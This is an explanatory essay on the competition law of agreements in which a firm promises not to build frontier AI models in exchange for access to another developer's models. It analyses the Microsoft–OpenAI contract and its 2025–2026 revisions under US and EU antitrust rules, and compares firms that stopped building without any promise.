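# Agreements not to build frontier AI: when they help safety and when they are cartels

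## What a promise not to build frontier AI is, and which competition rules apply

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, train such models, and many more pay to use them. In a no-build agreement, one firm promises not to develop frontier models in return for access to another firm's models. Microsoft once made such a promise to OpenAI.

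People who worry about AI safety may welcome such a contract because it leaves one fewer company racing to train the most powerful systems. Competition lawyers (antitrust lawyers in the US) may dislike it for the same reason, since agreements to stay out of another firm's business are one of the oldest concerns of their field.

### The parts of the contract

Here, firm A is the leading developer, and firm B promises not to build frontier AI. B gives something up only if it is able to build frontier AI. It might be a technology company with its own data centres, or an AI developer that has fallen behind.

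The broadest promise stops B from doing any frontier work, including research. A narrower promise caps training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, and leaves B free below the cap. A cap is practical for drafters because B can estimate the compute before a training run starts, whereas nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until it exists. An even narrower promise might keep B out of a single use, such as coding assistants, and leave it free to build for others. The promise may last for a fixed number of years, or for as long as the access does, perhaps with some months added. In PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays*, the antitrust lawyer Minna Naranjo advises firms that want exclusivity in AI partnerships to limit it "by duration, product scope, customer segment or use case".

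Access also comes in several grades. In the simplest, B pays to send requests to A's computers through an interface, and A keeps control of the model. A licence might let B put A's model inside its own products. If B receives the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can run and alter the model on its own machines, and A will struggle to take it back. A might also share research results, but these would help B train its own model, so A is unlikely to share them without limiting what B does next.

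The large American developers' terms of service already forbid paying customers from extracting a model's outputs in some ways to copy it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes the three firms sharing information to catch offenders. Such a term bars B from building with A's answers but, unlike a no-build promise, leaves B free to train a rival model on its own data.

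### Why anyone would want one

B is attracted mostly by the money it would save. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic agreed to a $45 billion deal for computing power from SpaceX to train and run its models. A firm that stops training can put the training portion of such spending into products.

B could buy access without promising anything, so the promise has to get it something extra, perhaps weights that A does not sell or security of supply. B has reason to worry about supply. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a Vanderbilt policy paper, describes the case of Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool ran by default on an Anthropic model. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access when reports surfaced that OpenAI might buy the startup.

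A loses a rival and gains a customer, and it can share more with B because B will not turn the knowledge against it.

A promise not to build frontier AI could benefit everyone else by making the race less crowded. Racing here means that developers cut safety work because they fear a rival will get ahead. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, borrows an account of the problem from Amanda Askell and colleagues, in which all the developers would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest to defect. Removing a developer might ease the pressure to cut safety work, but it also leaves customers with fewer suppliers and the remaining suppliers with less reason to keep prices down.

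OpenAI's charter, its public statement of principles, contains a commitment similar to a no-build promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under this commitment, the firm that stops would help the one that continues, whereas under a no-build agreement the firm that stops receives payment.

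### What it is not

A firm may decide on its own not to build frontier AI. Section 1 of the *Sherman Act*, the main American law on anticompetitive agreements, applies only where there is an agreement, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a pause by one firm acting alone involves none. On Felstead's reading, a bare commitment to stop competing, like the one in OpenAI's charter, could be purely unilateral, but the charter also mentions working out details in "case-by-case agreements", which would involve a second party.

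It can be hard to tell a firm's own decision from an agreement, because an agreement needs no signature. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the firms need only have expressed a shared will to cooperate. European law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms reach no agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of running the risks of competition. So if B closes its training programme the week after A offers it an unusually large discount, a regulator would want to know what the two discussed.

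When A buys B in a merger, the combined company is free to close B's training programme, and the Commission's guidelines do not treat companies under the same decisive influence as competitors. Authorities instead review the purchase itself, in the United States under section 7 of the Clayton Act. Under a no-build agreement, by contrast, B remains independent, can compete with A in everything outside the promise, and can return to building frontier AI when the promise ends.

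In a mutual pause, several developers promise to slow or stop. No developer stays in the lead, and none needs to receive access. Four subscribers to AI services alleged such an arrangement in a September 2026 lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

### The American rules

The Sherman Act, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1890, makes every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" illegal. Violations are felonies, punishable by fines of up to $100 million for a company, and up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. Only the Department of Justice can bring criminal cases, but the Federal Trade Commission, the states and private plaintiffs can also sue.

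Read literally, the statute would ban many ordinary contracts, since most contracts restrain somebody's trade a little. Courts therefore read it as banning only unreasonable restraints. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018) sets out the two ways courts identify them.

Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain types of agreement without hearing their justification, because they "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output". The rule typically applies only to horizontal agreements, meaning those between firms that compete, or could compete, in the same market. Price fixing is the standard example, and others include dividing up markets and restricting output. Felstead (2025) notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, and no-build agreements are unfamiliar.

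Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which runs in three steps:

1. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition, and with it consumers, in a particular market. Direct proof would be higher prices, lower output or worse quality. Indirect proof is market power plus some evidence that the restraint does harm.
2. The defendant must then offer a reason why the restraint helps competition. Whether safety can count as such a reason is contested.
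3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that less restrictive means would reasonably achieve the same benefits.

Each step can decide a case. American Express barred shops from steering customers towards cards that cost the shops less, and the plaintiffs who challenged the rule lost at step one. The Supreme Court defined the market as the whole card business, including cardholders, and found the plaintiffs' evidence of harm in that market insufficient.

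That contract was vertical, meaning it was between a supplier and its customer. Courts judge nearly all vertical restraints under the rule of reason, and the Supreme Court insists on carefully defining the market first, since a supplier without market power can often do little harm. It has sometimes skipped that step for horizontal restraints. Whether a judge classifies a no-build agreement as vertical or horizontal may therefore settle much of the case before anyone discusses the agreement's effects.

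### The European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms that have as their "object or effect" the restriction of competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Of these, limiting technical development comes closest to describing a no-build promise. Prohibited agreements are automatically void.

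The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first asks whether an agreement restricts competition "by object", meaning that it is harmful by its nature. If it does, nobody needs to prove its effects. The CJEU's *LPFP v Autoridade da Concorrência* (2026) repeats that judges must interpret this category strictly. The case concerned Portuguese football clubs that agreed not to sign players who had broken their contracts because of the pandemic. The category covers mainly cartels that fix prices, limit production capacity or share out customers. Other agreements between competitors can qualify, such as those that exclude rivals from the market, but only if they have a "manifest anticompetitive rationale". To decide, a court examines the agreement's content, its economic and legal context, and its objectives.

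An agreement that passes this examination may still restrict competition "by effect". The test in the Commission's guidelines is whether the agreement has an appreciable negative effect on price, output, quality, variety or innovation, compared with the market that would have existed without it. For a no-build agreement, this requires estimating what B would have built, which is difficult and open to dispute.

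Unlike the American per se rule, European law allows a defence even for restrictions by object. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement if the firms prove that it meets all four of these conditions: it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress; it gives consumers a fair share of the benefit; it imposes only restrictions that are indispensable to achieving that benefit; and it does not let the firms eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

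Both systems also allow some restrictions that a larger lawful project needs. Lawyers call these ancillary restraints, and *Competitor Collaborations in the Age of AI* (Naranjo, Satia and Pfeiffer, 2026) applies the idea to AI partnerships.

### When a customer is also a potential competitor

A no-build agreement looks vertical because one company supplies the other. The two companies also look like competitors, because the promise is needed only if the buyer could do what the supplier does. Two companies can be supplier and customer while also competing. For example, SpaceX sells Anthropic computing power while its own AI business trains models that compete with Anthropic's.

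The harder case is a B that has never sold a frontier model. Competition rules can still apply if B is a potential competitor, meaning a firm outside a market with a real prospect of entering it. The American definition of an illegal conspiracy covers such firms. A Justice Department manual quoted in Felstead (2025) refers to an agreement between "competitors or potential competitors". The fullest European account is the CJEU's *Case C-307/18* (2020), about makers of generic drugs that had agreed with the drug company GSK to delay selling their versions of its medicine paroxetine. The test is whether, without the agreement, the outsider would have had "real and concrete possibilities" of entering the market. This requires more than a wish to enter, but entry need not be certain. The CJEU considers whether the outsider has a firm intention and an inherent ability to enter, which practical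 preparations can show, and whether it faces insurmountable barriers. For an AI firm, comparable preparations might be chips on order, a team of researchers and earlier models close to the frontier. Under the Commission's guidelines, entry must also be likely within a short period, and two of its regulations treat up to three years as short.

The CJEU also considers whether the established firm saw the other firm as a threat. If GSK saw the generic makers as a threat and paid them for that reason, that is evidence that they were a threat, and a larger payment is stronger evidence. By the same reasoning, if A gave B far better access than other customers get, and asked only that B not build frontier AI in return, a court could infer that A thought B had a serious chance of building it.

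Firms in different industries can still be potential competitors. Macfarlanes' *A cautionary tale* describes a partnership between EDP, a Portuguese electricity company, and the owner of the Continente supermarkets, in which each promised to stay out of the other's market for two years. Portugal's competition authority fined them €38.3 million, which a court reduced to €34.4 million. During the appeals, the CJEU held that the mere existence of such a clause is "a strong indication" of potential competition, though LexBlog's *EDP* (2023) points out that it creates no presumption and that the context still matters. The Lisbon Court of Appeal then upheld the reduced fines, as Iberian Lawyer's *TRL upholds €34.4m sanctions to EDP & SONAE* reports. The CJEU's inference is sensible enough, because firms rarely bargain to keep out a company they don't expect to compete with, though it is somewhat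 circular to treat the promise as evidence that the promise mattered.

In Europe, the classification affects whether an agreement can be exempt from the full Article 101 analysis. A European Commission regulation in force since 2022 exempts most vertical agreements if the supplier and buyer each hold no more than 30% of the relevant market. It covers a buyer's promise not to make competing goods only if the promise lasts five years or less. It generally does not cover agreements in which the buyer is an actual or potential competitor of the supplier, with exceptions for cases such as a manufacturer that also runs shops and sells to other shopkeepers. An agreement that loses the exemption is not automatically illegal, but it must go through the full analysis.

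### Four invented deals

The same two firms can make very different arrangements. In each of these variants, A leads the field and B can build frontier models.

1. B promises not to train any model above a fixed cap on training compute for ten years. In return it gets ordinary paid access to A's models.
2. A gives B its model weights and its research results. B promises not to develop frontier models while the sharing lasts and for one year after it ends.
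3. B buys access to A's models and closes its own training programme. It promises nothing and may start again whenever it likes.
4. A, B and two other leading developers all promise to stop developing frontier models.

At first, variants 1, 2 and 3 leave the same number of firms at the frontier, but they differ in what holds B back afterwards. In variant 1, B is bound for a decade in exchange for something it could probably have bought anyway. In variant 2, B receives material that A would be unlikely to sell to a stranger, and is bound only until a year after the supply ends. Variant 3 depends on whether A asked B to stop, which may not appear in any contract. Variant 4 has no supplier and no customer, so it is a horizontal agreement from the start.

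## Microsoft's promise to OpenAI, and firms that stopped building without one

Microsoft agreed not to build the most advanced AI and received OpenAI's technology in return. The two companies have rewritten their contract several times since 2019, but they did not weaken Microsoft's promise until October 2025.

### The 2019 investment and the AGI clause

In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, asked the board to approve a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. Their confidential memo became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the future of OpenAI, which went to trial in April 2026. GeekWire reports that Scott warned that Google had used its own AI training infrastructure to pull ahead.

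OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes its July 2019 announcement, in which OpenAI planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. According to Groza's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control*, Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI had to rent its computing power from Microsoft.

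OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access if it determined that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, this was meant to keep a world-changing technology from being controlled solely by one profit-driven company. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations at the time because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

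The 36-page contract of 2019 also became public as a trial exhibit. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a short news item, quotes its definition of AGI, which is nearly word for word the one in OpenAI's charter and is based on outperforming humans at economically valuable work. OpenAI's public announcement of the deal instead described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human. Neither definition includes a test that a board could run.

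The companies added a financial test in 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more. Under this "Sufficient AGI" definition, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits that investors were entitled to. Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation. Its own maximum was $92 billion, on an investment of $13 billion. California Insider reports from the trial that this target would grow by 20% a year from 2025, which would have raised the sum that OpenAI's AI had to be capable of earning.

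Such a clause is an unusual risk for a firm that has promised not to build. Microsoft could have lost access to new models just when they became most valuable, with no comparable model of its own. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a related point in his testimony. When Musk's lawyer remarked that the $92 billion was "not bad", Nadella answered that Microsoft had taken a risk in its research and development as well as its investment, by outsourcing the work.

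### How far the promise went

Most of what the public knows about Microsoft's side of the bargain comes from journalists, and their accounts differ.

The broadest account of Microsoft's promise comes from the Wall Street Journal. According to The Decoder's 2025 summary of the Journal's report, the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology also ran through 2030, so the promise and the access would have ended together.

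Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, also describe a bar on Microsoft's own AGI research, and add that the agreement capped the size of the models Microsoft could train. Mustafa Suleyman, who had run Microsoft's consumer AI business since March 2024, told them, "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation". They describe the cap as a limit on calculations per second, but it almost certainly applied to total training compute, because Microsoft could have made up for a per-second limit by training for longer.

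*Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) gives a narrower account, in which the contract barred Microsoft from developing AGI on its own "using OpenAI's research". On this reading, Microsoft could always have built AGI from its own ideas. But later in the article Ticong refers to an "earlier ban" on pursuing AGI without OpenAI, which fits the broader reading.

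The companies' statements support the broad reading. When they rewrote the contract in October 2025, they announced that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI". The word "now" would be odd if Microsoft had always been free to do so. Suleyman, who worked under the restriction, also described a general limit. The 2019 contract is in the trial record, and its text and that of later amendments would settle the matter.

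The two readings may have been closer in practice than they look. Microsoft's researchers had access to OpenAI's methods, so Microsoft would have struggled to prove that a later model did not draw on them. The difference still matters in law, because courts consider it when they decide whether a restriction is a legitimate part of a larger deal. A ban on building rivals out of OpenAI's research protects something OpenAI handed over, whereas a ban on all AGI work also stops Microsoft from competing with its own ideas.

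A bar on "AGI" is also hard to enforce on its own, because a developer can always describe its next model as something less, so the cap on training compute was probably the main constraint in practice. The cap still allowed smaller models, and Microsoft began developing a family of cheap ones called Phi after OpenAI's Arrakis, a model meant to save Microsoft money, had failed.

Microsoft also did not always get the access it had bargained for. It hired Suleyman from Inflection, an AI developer he had founded, partly to reduce its dependence on OpenAI. He then had trouble replicating OpenAI's models and complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its contractual obligations, at one point directly to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. The Decoder reports that OpenAI shared information selectively, which made it hard for Microsoft's teams to understand techniques such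 as "chain of thought", in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. A firm that has agreed not to build its own models has limited means of retaliating when a partner withholds information, because the agreement rules out the obvious threat of building them.

### The rewrites of October 2025 and April 2026

By the summer of 2025, OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit business, but Microsoft, its biggest outside investor, could veto the plan. Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and extend its rights beyond 2030, which required OpenAI's agreement.

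They announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025. Several of the terms published by OpenAI (2025) bear on Microsoft's promise:

- Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners.
- If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI, the models would have to respect compute thresholds. These were "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today".
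- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and would cover models built after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until 2030, or until AGI if that came sooner.
- OpenAI could no longer declare AGI by itself. An independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration.

So Microsoft exchanged a broad promise for a narrow one. The remaining limit applied only where Microsoft worked with OpenAI's material, and it was too high to affect models of the usual size at the time. It could still have mattered later, because developers use more training compute each year.

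Microsoft also had deeper access than an ordinary customer. Its research rights, which could expire in 2030, covered methods and models that OpenAI kept for internal use. Microsoft separately retained rights to the model weights, the design of the models and the code for running and adapting them. That material gives a company a considerable head start if it decides to build its own models, which explains why OpenAI would want some limit on its use.

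Microsoft and OpenAI remained financially tied after the new agreement. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft would therefore lose money as both a shareholder and a cloud provider if its own models did OpenAI serious damage. A stake of that size reduces a firm's incentive to compete, even without a promise not to.

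In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that their October terms still held, but two months later they changed them again. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would breach the existing contract.

Under the agreement of 27 April 2026, Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 but lost its exclusivity, and OpenAI gained the right to serve customers on any cloud. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reports that the clause is gone.

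The compute thresholds of October 2025 applied until someone declared AGI, but a contract without an AGI clause has no obvious procedure for declaring it. The announced terms do not settle whether the thresholds still bind Microsoft or what would end them.

### What Microsoft has built since

Nine days after the October 2025 agreement, Suleyman announced a new team to work towards what he called "humanist superintelligence". He described the arrangement as "a best-of-both environment", in which Microsoft could pursue its own systems while working closely with OpenAI. His chief scientist was Karén Simonyan, who had come with him from Inflection. Suleyman expected Microsoft to take several years to get fully onto this path.

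In June 2026 Microsoft presented MAI-Thinking-1. Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) relays the company's claims that users preferred the model to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind tests and that it matched Claude Opus 4.6 on coding. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reports that a month later Microsoft was using its own models for some features that had run on OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In an August interview with Foley (2026) in *Microsoft 2.5*, Ali Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, described its long-term mission as self-sufficiency.

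In October 2026, less than a year after the promise ended, Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, a base model, which is the product of the first and most expensive stage of training. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active at a time. Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computing power. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), relays Business Insider's account of the meeting, which says that Microsoft made the comparison in private, using technical information it held about OpenAI's models. Microsoft was still OpenAI's customer at the time.

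Microsoft released seven more models on 17 November, some of them cheap alternatives to the leading ones. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Code 2 has 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price.

These results bear on whether Microsoft was a potential competitor when it made its promise. A company that can train a model of this class within a year of regaining the freedom to do so probably had a real prospect of entering earlier. But a court would look at the facts at the time of the agreement. In 2019, Microsoft's executives told the board that Google was ahead, and few firms could have built a frontier model. The case that Microsoft was a potential competitor is much stronger for the years after 2023, when it had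 the money, the data centres and, soon afterwards, Suleyman's team.

The cheaper models also give a rough idea of what customers may have gone without, though Microsoft might not have made them sooner even if it had been free to. Anyone who wanted fewer companies racing might see this as a benefit, but whether it was one depends on how the remaining developers behaved.

### The restraint on OpenAI

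The best-known private antitrust case about the partnership challenges OpenAI's promise to Microsoft. In *Bryant v. Microsoft*, eleven people who had paid for ChatGPT sued over OpenAI's duty to buy its computing power from Microsoft. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2025) describes the two firms as horizontal competitors because Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT sought the same users. The plaintiffs allege that Microsoft restricted OpenAI's computing power while it prepared its own products, and that this kept ChatGPT expensive and slow.

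The plaintiffs' main evidence is what happened after Microsoft allowed OpenAI to buy computing power from Google in June 2025. They allege that the price OpenAI charged developers per token (a unit of text) immediately fell by 80%, and that new features followed quickly. They call this a natural experiment. It is suggestive, but AI prices were falling across the industry at the time, partly because the Chinese developer DeepSeek had started a price war. The plaintiffs also paid for monthly subscriptions, not tokens. By their own account, those subscriptions cost about $20 in both early 2023 and October 2025, so they have to argue that the harm was to quality.

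Microsoft asked the court in December 2025 to dismiss the case or send it to arbitration. Law360's *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* records Microsoft's view that the suit was devoid of fact and economic sense. *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed* (Miller, 2026) reports that the company's lawyers argued at an April 2026 hearing that any injury was indirect and speculative. In September, Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to force the claims into arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

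The case shows that the partnership does not fit the usual categories well. Microsoft and OpenAI competed for chatbot users, and by March 2023 for business customers as well, but Microsoft was largely OpenAI's customer for the underlying models and had promised to remain one. Customers would find Microsoft's promise harder to challenge than OpenAI's. The subscribers in *Bryant* could point to a product they had bought, but a plaintiff challenging Microsoft's promise would have to show what a model that never existed would have cost.

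The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, the European Commission and the German competition authority all considered whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI amounted to a merger, and none concluded that it did. The British inquiry ended in March 2025, although Microsoft had acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The merger reviews were about who controlled OpenAI, so they were a poor way to find out what Microsoft had agreed not to do. Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU treaty cover agreements of every kind, including a written promise not to develop a technology. Groza therefore goes too far in arguing that the reviews expose a gap because competition law has no meaningful tool for collaborations that are neither mergers nor cartels.

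### Firms that stopped with no known promise

Other firms have left the frontier, or decided not to try for it, without any known contract that required them to.

Apple had been developing its own AI models for its phones and computers. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration to base the next generation of Apple's models on Google's Gemini models. Apple chose Google after comparing the available options, and the companies did not announce any commitment by Apple to stop its own research.

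Three startups cut back in 2024 after licence-and-hire deals. In such a deal, a large company hires a startup's leaders and many of its researchers and pays to license its technology, while the startup remains a separate firm.

Inflection was the first of these firms to stop. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their colleagues, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection turned to selling AI tools to businesses. The deal removed a frontier developer while Microsoft was itself bound by its promise to OpenAI to hold back from the frontier.

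Adept, which had been building both general-purpose models and software agents, made a similar deal with Amazon in June 2024. Several of its founders left for Amazon, and the remaining company concentrated on agents. Adept said that if it had continued with both, it would have had to devote much of its attention to raising money for the models. In August 2024 the founders of Character.AI, a chatbot company, returned to Google with part of their research team. Google took a non-exclusive licence to the startup's technology, and Character.AI said it would make more use of other developers' models.

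These three deals differ from a no-build agreement in more than the missing promise. The startups received money for technology they had already made, whereas Microsoft received a supply of technology from OpenAI. A startup that has lost its best researchers may be unable to train a frontier model even if it is free to, so the buyer has little need for a promise. Competition authorities can instead review such a deal under merger law, as the British authority did when it treated the Inflection deal as a merger and cleared it in September 2024.

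### How courts tell a promise from a choice

If a court knows only that a firm is not building, it cannot tell whether the firm promised not to or decided on its own. American judges have faced this problem over internet search. Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser, and Apple has never launched a general search engine of its own.

California Crane School, which had bought advertising from Google, sued both companies. It claimed that the public contract about the default setting concealed a secret one, in which Apple promised not to compete in search. If true, that would be an agreement between potential competitors to stay out of each other's business, and the per se rule might apply. Judge Pitts of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who would later hear *Bryant*, dismissed the claim in *California Crane School, Inc. v.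 Google LLC* (2024). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed the dismissal in 2025.

Neither court decided whether Apple had made the promise. The case ended before the plaintiff could demand documents from the companies. To get that far, a plaintiff must allege facts that make an illegal agreement plausible, and facts "merely consistent with" one are not enough.

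The judges looked first for direct evidence. The public contract contained no promise by Apple not to compete, and the school had to point to something specific rather than assert that such a promise existed somewhere in the companies' written agreements.

Circumstantial evidence can also be enough. Courts usually want to see competitors behaving in parallel, such as adopting similar policies at about the same time, together with "plus factors" that make independent decisions less likely. One such factor is a company acting against its own interest. The school pointed to the public contract, meetings between the two chief executives, and the absence of an Apple search engine. The Ninth Circuit found innocent explanations for all three. The contract benefited both companies, and executives of companies with a large contract between them can be expected to meet. The judges thought the cost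 of developing a search engine and the difficulty of competing with existing ones were at least as likely as an agreement to explain why Apple didn't have one.

The most useful part of the ruling for AI is its description of what the complaint lacked. The school alleged that Apple had worked on a search engine but didn't say how far the work had got, when Apple abandoned it, or why. A plaintiff in an AI case would want these details, because cost would naturally explain why a firm that had never bought the chips didn't build a model, but would be a much weaker explanation for abandoning a half-finished training run.

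The school also tried to reopen the case with two agreements between Apple and Google that emerged in the US government's lawsuit against Google, but it was too late. The documents had been on the Justice Department's website since November 2023, months before the hearing on whether to dismiss the case, and a diligent plaintiff would have found them. The appeal ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, but it applies ordinary rules that any judge would start from.

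The government won its own lawsuit in August 2024, when Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying for default positions. Apple received an estimated $20 billion of these payments in 2022, and Mehta found that the prospect of losing the money discouraged it from launching its own search engine. The government relied on section 2 of the Sherman Act, which covers monopolisation and does not require a conspiracy, so it did not have to prove that Apple had promised anything.

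The two cases are consistent because the plaintiffs had to prove different things. California Crane School had to show a promise and could not. The government had to show that a monopolist's contracts kept rivals weak, and a payment can do that by making entry expensive, even if the other firm remains formally free to enter. A dominant AI developer could therefore be liable for an arrangement in which its customer promises nothing. A smaller developer would face less risk of this, since section 2 is aimed at firms that have monopoly power or are close to it.

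Google pays Apple for search, so Apple would lose that income if it built its own search engine. Apple pays Google for Gemini, however, and would save money by building a model good enough to replace it. The search payments therefore give Apple a much stronger reason not to compete, and a court that was suspicious of them would have less reason to be suspicious of the Gemini deal.

Microsoft's promise is easy to prove by comparison, though its exact scope is in doubt. The promise was part of a written contract, people who worked under it described it to journalists, and Microsoft and OpenAI both announced its removal.

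| Firm | What it gave up | What it received | Did it promise not to build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, until October 2025 | Its own AGI work until 2030, and training above a compute cap | OpenAI's technology, with access that could end at AGI | Yes, though reports differ on whether the promise covered all AGI work |
| Microsoft, from October 2025 | Training above high compute thresholds when using OpenAI's technology to develop AGI | OpenAI's models and products through 2032 | Only within that limit, which may have lapsed in April 2026 |
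| Apple, in AI | Sole reliance on its own models | Google's Gemini models as a basis for its own | No known promise |
| Apple, in search | A general search engine of its own | A share of Google's search revenue, about $20 billion in 2022 | Alleged, but the plaintiff could not support the claim |
| Inflection | Its place among frontier developers | Reportedly about $650 million from Microsoft, which hired most of its staff | No known promise |
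| Adept | Its plan to build general-purpose models | Payment from Amazon for a licence, while several founders left for Amazon | No known promise |
| Character.AI | Much of its own model development | Payment from Google for a licence, while its founders left for Google | No known promise |

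## When a promise not to compete is a lawful part of a larger deal

Proof that Microsoft promised not to build its own AGI would not be enough to show that the promise was illegal. A restaurant's buyer will usually want the seller to promise not to open another one across the street, and courts enforce such promises because few people would buy the restaurant without one. Such a promise is an ancillary restraint, meaning a limit on competition that is subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary to it. The per se rule can apply to a naked restraint, which serves no purpose except to limit competition.

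### How the test developed

*Deslandes v. McDonald's*, a law journal note (Sweat, 2025), traces the distinction to *Mitchel v. Reynolds*, an English case of 1711. Mitchel leased a bakery that Reynolds had run, and Reynolds promised not to work as a baker in the same parish for five years, backed by a £50 bond. Reynolds broke the promise and Mitchel sued. The judges thought that a promise not to trade anywhere in the kingdom would be void, because it would benefit nobody, but they were willing to enforce one that covered a particular place and had a good reason behind it. In this case, the bakery would be worth much less to Mitchel if Reynolds could set up next door and take the customers back.

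William Howard Taft, then a judge and later the US president, brought the idea into the Sherman Act in *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co.* (1898). The defendants were iron pipe makers who had agreed among themselves who would win each contract. Taft held that a court can uphold a restraint only if the contract has a lawful main purpose and needs the restraint to achieve it. The pipe makers had no main purpose besides avoiding competition. One restraint Taft considered acceptable was a buyer's promise not to use the property it has bought to compete with the seller's remaining business. This is close to a no-build agreement, but Taft's buyer gives up only the use of that property to compete, and can still compete by other means.

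*Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985) was one of two appeals court decisions in the 1980s that made the test easier for defendants. A home furnishings shop and a building supplies shop had opened side by side, and each had promised not to sell the other's main products. Judge Frank Easterbrook held that a court should look at such a promise as of the time the firms made it. If the promise might have helped a productive venture succeed, the court must apply the rule of reason.

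In *Rothery Storage & Van Co. v. Atlas Van Lines* (1986), Atlas, a national moving company, refused to keep working with local movers who also carried long-distance loads on their own account. Judge Robert Bork upheld the policy, partly because the movers could otherwise use Atlas's equipment, training and name to win business for themselves, which economists call free-riding. OpenAI could make much the same argument about Microsoft.

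### Four questions

American courts now have two main requirements. The restraint must be subordinate to a legitimate collaboration, and it must be reasonably necessary to achieve the collaboration's benefits. Judges also consider how much the restraint covers and how long it lasts, so the test is easiest to apply as four questions:

1. Is there a real joint project? The firms must be combining something, such as money, technology or staff, to make a product or do research.
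2. Is the promise subordinate to the project? It is a bad sign if the firm that receives the promise values it more than anything the project will produce.
3. Is the promise reasonably necessary? It should solve a problem that would otherwise hold the project back, such as free-riding.
4. Is the promise no wider or longer than the problem requires? Protecting a secret for a year may be necessary even if protecting it for twenty years is not.

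A promise that passes is not automatically lawful. It escapes the per se rule but still has to survive the rule of reason.

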